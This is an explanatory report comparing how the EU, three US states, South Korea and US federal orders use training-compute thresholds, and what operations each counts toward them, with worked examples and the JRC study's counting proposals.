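# Training compute as a compliance metric: can it be compared across countries?

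## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used that number to decide which developers have extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Several US states set their threshold at 10^26. Whether the two thresholds are really ten times apart depends on which operations each law covers, how developers count them, and whether anyone else can check the result.

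### FLOP and FLOP/s

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers. The name refers to how computers store these numbers, as a row of digits and a scale. For example, 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3.

FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed; a chip's theoretical peak is then the car's top speed. Distance can't be worked out from speed alone, so a regulator who knows which chips a company owns does not yet know how much computation went into any of its models.

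Training compute totals are easier to picture as time. For example, if each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster sustains 5 × 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the cluster runs at 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing a training run's total compute by that speed gives the time the run would take.

| Training compute | What lies near it | Time on the illustrative cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 | 6 hours |
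| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25; Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 | 23 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | About five times GPT-4 | 7 to 8 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | About fifty times GPT-4 | 6 years |

A cluster ten times as large would finish each run in a tenth of the time, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 23 days. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 are those that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI training. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

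None of these landmarks stays at the frontier for long. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, mostly because developers used more chips, and to a lesser extent because chips got faster and runs got longer. At that pace, a developer whose largest run matched Llama 3.1 405B would reach 10^26 FLOP in under a year and 10^27 about a year and a half later. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by mid-2024.

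### Where the operations go

Development of a language model starts with pre-training. Developers run the model on a very large body of data, usually text from public sources, and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it better predicts what comes next. In post-training, they use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automated checks prefer. Once the model is in use, each answer requires inference, which means running the model to produce an output.

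For most of the period in which lawmakers were considering thresholds, pre-training used far more compute than post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate from Meta's published details that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% of what pre-training took. They had to guess how many examples the model processed at each step, but the share would still be small if that guess were off by a factor of several. Post-training's share has since started to grow. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 20% of its compute on post-training, and Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier. This is a single published case, and most developers give no breakdown.

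Each inference takes little compute, but there are very many of them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate for GPT-3 of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, so a trillion inferences use as much compute as the training run. If each inference produces one fragment of a word, 100 million users who each generate a thousand fragments a day will match the training run in ten days. Thresholds based on training compute don't count inference. That made sense as long as more inference only meant serving more customers, but it makes less sense where a developer can get better answers by using more compute on each one.

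### Why lawmakers expected the number to matter

The case for counting operations rests on a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As a developer enlarges a model and trains it on more data, the model's loss (a measure of the error in its predictions) falls along a smooth curve. Compute is a convenient summary of both changes because more parameters and more data each require more operations. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower losses, and OpenAI found that a curve fitted to its smaller models predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately. Abilities also tend to widen as loss falls, though much less evenly, since a skill can be absent in one model and present in the next size up. So a planned run ten times larger than the last was reason to expect a more capable model, including some abilities that nobody had yet been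 able to test for. How far the link holds, and whether it extends from capability to danger, is disputed.

Erben and colleagues say training compute has four advantages as a regulatory measure. The first is that it correlates with capability, though they note that this correlation has weakened as developers have turned to reinforcement learning, model-generated data and longer computation when a model is used. They still consider training compute the best proxy for capability available before a model is released.

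Timing is probably the strongest of the four. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large run, and so knows roughly how many operations it will take. Erben and colleagues think that developers can typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can get test results only once a model exists, and can count its users only after release. But there is no model to test when such an early notice is sent, and Erben and colleagues concede that the notice may give little information about risk.

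They also claim that outsiders can verify how much compute a developer used. Training runs on physical machines, often owned by a cloud company, which can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without reading the customer's data or code. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious, noting that an outside laboratory can repeat a safety test, whereas checking training compute may require the ability to monitor a developer's computing resources. They add that it matters who does the checking. Under an earlier AI policy in New York, companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

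The last advantage is that training runs that use more compute generally cost more. A run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a threshold covers companies with large budgets and spares universities, small firms and individual researchers, without a separate rule about company size. A fixed threshold does this less well over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years between 2004 and 2024. At that rate, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run halves every two years, and the same threshold covers smaller and smaller developers.

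### How the idea entered law

The idea of a compute threshold came partly from the AI industry. In April 2023 Jason Matheny of RAND, a US research organisation, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that developers should report any training run above 10^27 operations. In May OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing very advanced systems. The same week, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available, but said better algorithms would probably make it obsolete. By July Gillian Hadfield and other scholars were calling for national registries of large models.

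President Biden gave the idea legal force on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register on 1 November as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order set a preliminary threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (integer operations are the same kind of arithmetic step on whole numbers). Companies training models above this threshold were to tell the government about their training plans, their safety and security measures, and the results of tests in which experts try to elicit harmful behaviour. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which need far less computation than general language models and would have been missed by the higher threshold. The order also required US cloud companies to identify certain foreign customers who trained large models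 on their machines.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement the reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and his administration called for a review of the actions agencies had taken under it. California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, also used 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but several states now have laws that use the same figure.

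### Crossing a line and comparing amounts

All of these instruments use compute as a trigger. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything whose measured quantity exceeds a fixed value gets more scrutiny. US banking law, for example, treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. Under such a rule, how far a figure is above or below the threshold doesn't matter.

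The other use of training compute is to compare amounts. A regulator may want to know whether one developer's model took three times as much computation as another's, or whether a duty that starts at 10^26 in one country is ten times more lenient than one that starts at 10^25 elsewhere. Enforcement can also require comparing amounts. Erben and colleagues suggest that authorities look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which might be a sign of under-reporting. That check works only if the reported figures are comparable.

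A legal threshold can tolerate a good deal of error for models well clear of it. Erben and colleagues note that overestimating a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25 makes little difference when thresholds are spaced a factor of ten apart. But the same doubling would move a run of 0.8 × 10^25 from outside the EU presumption to inside it. When comparing two developers, a factor of two may be the entire difference between them, and may come from how they count compute.

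The published arguments mostly defend the first use. Pistillo and colleagues want compute to serve as a filter and as a trigger for closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues accept it, if at all, as a cheap first screen, and advise against using it alone. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time. It does not follow that the same figure can bear comparison across borders, which is a heavier load. Four tests separate the cases:

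1. Same definition. Two figures must cover the same operations. Pistillo and colleagues note that most published estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's count extends to fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, that is, training data which a model has produced.
2. Same calculation. Developers who agree on what to count can still count differently. One may multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, while another works from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues find no standard method that holds across different kinds of model and training.
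3. Checkable by others. Someone other than the developer must be able to confirm the figure, and to notice when a developer has reported nothing.
4. Related to the risk that the law is about. A precise, verified count is of little use to a regulator if the danger depends on something else, such as what data the model learned from or how much computation it uses after release.

A legal trigger can work even if the first two are only roughly met, provided that few models fall close to the threshold. Comparing countries requires more precision, because any difference in definition or method directly affects the result.

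## Which compute thresholds apply in which countries?

Five laws impose duties based on training compute. The laws in the European Union, California and South Korea are in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the other four use 10^26. The US federal government no longer has a compute threshold. China, Japan and the United Kingdom have not set a compute threshold in law. The table shows the rules as of autumn 2026.

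| Instrument | Amount | Further condition | Duties triggered | In effect | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider may contest the presumption | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, plus the duties in the next row | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | The model can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
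| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; the model must have a link to New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
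| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and potential for widespread, significant harm | Risk management, incident response and reports | 22 January 2026; fines after a grace period | Ministry of Science and ICT |
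| US Executive Order 14409 | None | Result on a classified test of cyber capabilities | None; participation is voluntary | 2 June 2026 | None |

### The EU: a presumption that works in both directions

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

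The company that puts the model on the EU market, called the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may present a substantiated argument that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

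The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under an annex to the Act, the Commission must consider the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, whatever its compute. A provider with new reasons to object to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

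The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the presumption should become easier to rebut as those models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced when the EU negotiated the Act, but a provider releasing one today could plausibly show that many others outperform it. However, the Act treats successful rebuttals as exceptions. If most new notifications included a good rebuttal, the Commission would have reason to change the threshold, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation.

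The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is used to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act's definition of such models contains no number, but the Commission added an indicative criterion in guidelines issued in July 2025. Under that criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, though a smaller model can if it is general enough. The guidelines do not bind courts. The figure is unrelated to the 10^23 threshold for biological models in the revoked US order.

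In the EU, providers of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP face mostly documentation requirements, with safety requirements added above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The US states: a definition narrowed by revenue

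The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, was the first of the three state laws, and New York and Illinois then adopted versions of it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three as using the same core template, and their definitions support this. Each law covers "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer".

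A frontier developer's obligations also depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" had gross revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, some provisions in California apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to large ones.

Under the amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as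 a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. They must also file a disclosure statement that names their significant owners and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

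The penalties apply to even fewer developers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from a large frontier developer, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. A small developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but face no fine. SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same gap.

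Illinois goes further than the other two in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement in the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. California's bill once included audits too, starting in 2030, but an analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among several changes made to meet opposition.

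New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing most of its text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In late October 2026, Public.Law's copy of the codified act, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The Illinois act starts on the same day, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. From January 2027, a large developer in Illinois must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although the act does not require it to have one until January 2028. This gap probably matters little in practice, because SB 53 already requires large developers to have a framework.

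### What the difference in legal form changes

In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut, whereas US state laws use the threshold to define which models they cover. California's law therefore covers a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations even if its developer shows that it is mediocre, and a state regulator cannot extend coverage to a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations even if it turns out to be dangerous.

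California's legislators made two more changes to the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis. They took out foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and may recommend updates, which the legislature can adopt or ignore, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois also provide for reports that may recommend changes to their laws. New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, also covered any model produced by distilling a frontier model (training a new model on the frontier model's outputs), but the amended act has no such clause.

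Because the state laws rely on compute alone, a developer can tell from its own records whether they apply, without waiting for a regulator's judgement, and two developers with the same count get the same answer. However, a counting error can change whether the laws apply. If a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations but its developer's method of counting gives 0.9 × 10^26, the model falls below the 10^26 threshold, and no other provision of the state laws would cover it. Under the EU Act, the same proportional error matters only near 10^25, and even there the Commission can designate the model on other grounds. The state laws therefore depend more on accurate counts, although fewer models come near their higher threshold.

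### South Korea: compute as one condition of three

South Korea sets a compute threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act. The act and the decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree applied the safety duties to systems that used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and also met criteria set by the Minister of Science and ICT.

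According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the final decree and the ministry's guidelines cover a model only if its training compute has reached 10^26 operations, it represents state-of-the-art technology, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen gives the figure in operations per second, which must be a mistake.

The extra conditions make the Korean rule the narrowest of the five on paper. A large but outdated model falls outside it. Such a model might also escape the EU rule, but its developer would first have to rebut a presumption. Early press coverage fits this reading. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that only a very limited set of advanced models would qualify. A Slashdot summary, *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, reported a Korean view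 that no current model did, but it is second-hand and gives no figures. Both articles contrast Korea's technical threshold with an EU approach based on how people use AI. That contrast holds for the EU's rules on high-risk uses, but it leaves out Article 51, which also sets a compute threshold, ten times lower than Korea's.

A developer that meets all three conditions must run a risk-management programme throughout the model's life, with assessments by a group independent of its development and business teams. It must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, follow up within seven days, and file a final report within 15 days. It must also submit documentation of its safety measures within three months of determining that its model qualifies. The ministry can inspect companies and order corrections, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000),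 and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for the first year.

### The US federal government and countries without a threshold

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 identifies models by testing their capabilities, whereas the revoked 2023 order counted operations. Its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. Section 3 directs several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination, in consultation with other officials.

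The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for this work. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot determine on its own whether a model qualifies and has to ask the government through a voluntary framework. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing or preclearance requirement.

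Testing a model's ability to attack computer systems comes closer to measuring danger than counting training operations does, but it covers fewer risks. A model could score poorly on a cyber benchmark and still be very good at helping someone design a pathogen. A classified test is also nearly useless for comparing countries, because a regulator in Brussels or Seoul cannot reproduce it or see how the models it regulates would score.

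The federal government may also challenge the state thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal state laws, so the thresholds stand unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

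New York lets developers meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. Executive Order 14409 requires neither incident reports nor audits, so it would not qualify in either state.

China's rules on generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, which is not binding, proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reaches a certain threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold. Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes research and use and has no compute threshold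 or penalties. The UK has no general AI statute and leaves AI to its existing regulators.

### Two models taken through every regime

Suppose one developer trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains one with 2 × 10^26. On the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, the first run would take about four months and the second about fifteen. Both models are available in all the places listed, and the second developer has almost no revenue.

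| Regime | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, any revenue | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, little revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All systemic-risk duties, unless a rebuttal succeeds | All systemic-risk duties, unless a rebuttal succeeds |
| California | Not covered | Transparency and incident reports only |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Not covered | Transparency and incident reports only |
| South Korea | No safety duties | Safety duties if the model is also state of the art and could cause widespread harm |
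| US federal | Depends on the cyber benchmark; voluntary | Depends on the cyber benchmark; voluntary |
| China, Japan, UK | No duty based on compute | No duty based on compute |

The first model is at five times the EU threshold and half the American one. Its developer, even with $50 billion in revenue, would have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report incidents under EU rules, but would have no obligations for it in the three states. Illinois encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require them to.

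The developer could still cross 10^26 operations without training a new model from scratch. New York and Illinois count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so slightly more than 5 × 10^25 additional operations of such training would put the model over the threshold.

The second model's training compute is twenty times the EU's threshold, and the EU has no exemption for low revenue. The maximum fine is a share of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with hardly any turnover still faces a fine of up to €15 million. In the states, the same developer is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report incidents and publish the short transparency report, but it doesn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

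A start-up could spend billions of its investors' dollars on a training run before selling anything and still fall below the revenue threshold, because the test counts the previous year's sales and not money raised. A subsidiary of a large company would not fall below it in this way, because the test includes affiliates' revenue. New York also fully exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

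South Korea's safety duties have no revenue condition, so the second developer's obligations depend on whether its model is state of the art and could do widespread harm. Revenue does affect whether a foreign developer needs a representative in Korea. Eichen reports that a foreign company needs one only if its total revenue exceeds one trillion won, its AI revenue exceeds ten billion won, or it has at least a million daily users there. A foreign start-up below all three figures could owe the ministry a report within 24 hours of an incident, yet have nobody in the country for the ministry to contact.

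## Do the laws count the same operations?

A total such as 2 × 10^26 FLOP depends on which operations the developer adds up. Every law counts pre-training, but a developer may also have used compute for generating training text with an older model, for abandoned attempts, or for an earlier model whose parts it reused. The European Commission has given developers detailed instructions on such items. The three US states have a single sentence that covers training runs and later modifications but leaves most other items open. South Korea's draft decree, like the EU Act, referred to cumulative training compute, a phrase that does not by itself establish whether any of these items count.

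### What the texts require

Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities and methods meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex gives examples of what to include and what providers may leave out.

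That broad count applies at the 10^25 threshold. At the lower threshold of 10^23, providers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so one model can have two correct totals within the EU. If a small developer spends 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP on updating parameters and 0.5 × 10^23 on generating its own private training data, the model's cumulative compute is 1.4 × 10^23, but the model stays below the 10^23 threshold.

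California's counting clause is much shorter. It requires the total to include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later makes to an existing foundation model, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text have the same clause. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed Illinois act in matching terms.

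Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes both laws as counting cumulative compute. This is accurate, but the states' clause defines that total in terms of training runs, whereas Recital 111 defines it in terms of anything that makes the model more capable. The clause also sets only a minimum. Developers must count reinforcement learning, but the clause lists no exclusions and doesn't confirm that unlisted items are excluded. One lawyer could argue that a developer who generates its own training data is using that computing power to train the model. Another could reply that the legislatures listed runs and modifications, and that generating a dataset is neither.

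The states also differ from the EU, and perhaps from each other, on whose operations count. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 has a frontier model, but it is probably not a frontier developer because it has not used 10^26 operations itself. The Illinois bill lacks that phrase and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition. Since the definition includes the original run, the bill can more easily be read as covering the fine-tuner. The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify other people's models, with a threshold of a third of the original compute.

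The table compares the laws with counting rules that Erben and colleagues proposed in their study for the Joint Research Centre. "Unstated" means that the law's text does not address the item.

| Operations | EU, at the 10^25 threshold | California, New York, Illinois | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
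| Rollouts (the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning) | Included under the general rule | Unstated, but probably part of reinforcement learning | Included |
| Synthetic data that the developer makes and keeps private | Included, with discarded samples | Unstated | Excluded if other models could reuse it |
| Synthetic data from public sources | Excluded | Unstated | Excluded |
| Experiments, and failed runs that leave nothing in the model | Excluded | Unstated | Excluded |
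| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Unstated | Excluded |
| Merged models | Included, for all the merged parts | Unstated | Depends on the kind of merger |
| Frozen components from earlier models | Included | Included if they belong to the model being modified; otherwise unstated | Usually included |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Each operation counts once | Each operation counts once, integers too | Each operation counts once |

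### Synthetic data

The laws differ most on data written by a model. The European Commission tells providers to count the operations used to generate such data if it is not publicly accessible, including those used for samples they later discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

A provider may leave out the operations used to generate synthetic data if the data is public, on the ground that nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public data. This is practical, but it means that two developers can train on identical text and only the one that kept the text private has to count the operations used to generate it. A developer close to a threshold might lower its total by publishing the dataset, and the annex gives no date by which the data must be public. A developer that buys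 private synthetic data should count the operations the seller used to generate it, which the seller may never have disclosed.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data whenever other models could reuse the data. They compare such data with human-written text, which any developer can train on and whose production nobody counts. They also doubt that an auditor could work out which parts of a dataset came from a model, or which model, and they don't want to favour companies that buy data over companies that make it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission followed the recital, so EU providers have to count some compute that the Commission's outside experts recommended leaving out.

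### Rollouts, failures and experiments

Rollouts are a form of inference, and generating them can use far more compute than the parameter updates that follow. The EU's general rule covers rollouts because they contribute to the model's capabilities. The states' clause lists reinforcement learning without separating its parts, so the natural reading is that it includes rollouts.

Rollouts and synthetic data are more alike than the laws imply. A developer can have its model attempt a million problems and fine-tune it on the correct solutions, or it can reward correct solutions as the model produces them. Much of the computation is the same, but an American developer could call the first method "synthetic data", which the clause does not list, and would have to call the second "reinforcement learning", which it does. The label matters less in the EU, where both count as long as the data stays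 private.

Work that never reaches the final model is less contentious. The European Commission lets providers leave out evaluations, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and research that only gave staff knowledge. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned experimental branches, which they see as adding to general knowledge in the field. Under both approaches, a developer that trains ten test models before settling on a design counts only the final model.

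In the EU, if a developer generates a hundred answers and rejects ninety, the operations spent on those ninety still count because the other ten went into training. Operations spent on a failed synthetic data experiment do not count if the developer discards all of the results. The rule is less clear when a developer keeps a small part of a failed experiment, but the developer would seem to have to count the operations for the whole batch.

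The exclusions can also make the EU's total smaller than a state's. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and the Commission lets them leave out the repeated work. The states' clause has no such exception, and the repeated work is plainly part of the training run. If a run took 9.6 × 10^25 operations plus another 6% for recomputation, its total under a literal reading of the state laws would be about 1.02 × 10^26.

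### Merged and frozen models

Developers can build a model partly from existing ones by averaging the parameters of several trained models, using one model as a starting point, or attaching a new component to a model whose parameters they keep fixed. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute that went into the reused parameters in their total.

Erben and colleagues count compute differently depending on how a developer combines models. If the developer specialises two copies of the same base model and then merges them, they count the base once and add the specialised training of each copy. A base of 6 × 10^25 operations with two copies specialised using 10^25 each would come to 8 × 10^25. If the developer trains a text model and an image model separately and then joins them, they add the two totals. If it combines several existing models into a "mixture of experts", a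 design in which only some parts of the network process each input, they would count only the largest model.

In their example, a model made by combining ten others, each trained with 10^25 operations, would count as 10^26 operations under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under theirs. They argue that combining models mostly brings existing abilities together and rarely creates new ones, and they admit that a developer could hide operations by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence of this, but a legal definition that allowed it might encourage developers to start. The states' clause refers to a single original run and a preceding model, so it doesn't address a model with ten predecessors.

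During new training, a frozen parameter needs about four operations for each token (a fragment of text) instead of the usual six, because the developer doesn't update it. The new run therefore uses somewhat less compute, but in the EU the provider must still add the compute that produced the frozen part. California would count that earlier compute if the frozen part is the foundation model that the developer is modifying. California's clause doesn't specify whether to count the compute behind a frozen part that was never a foundation model, such as a component that only converts images into numbers.

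### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the number of operations a chip can carry out per second. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, however many bits the numbers use. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits. The states count integer and floating-point operations without weighting either, so the count for ordinary training is the same under all these laws.

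The laws' counts could diverge for models with extremely low precision. The experimental BitNet design replaces most multiplications with very simple operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual figure of about six operations per parameter per token might fall to 0.16 for such models. But they derive 0.16 from energy use (7.66 picojoules against 0.20), so it measures electricity saved, not operations avoided. It also fits badly with their advice to count every operation equally. Using 0.16, a run that the usual formula puts at 1.2 × 10^26 would come to about 3 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold. The state laws also count integer operations, which would probably bring most of the simpler operations back into the total. The EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction on precision does not settle whether integer ones count.

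### The JRC study's inclusion rules

Erben and colleagues wanted a definition that would survive new training methods, so they propose to include computation by default. For any doubtful item, a developer would ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

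If the answer to either is yes, the operations count. A further rule concerns small items. Developers need not track operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of total training compute, although a regulator could ask for any of them to be counted. (They would also have developers estimate the total by two methods and combine the results.)

The first test case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. The search does not update any parameters, so the answer to the first question is no. But the moves came from the program's current strategy and would be much less useful for training a different model, so the answer to the second is yes, and the search counts. Without the second question, the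 total would leave out more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model and no compute threshold would apply to it, but reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure.

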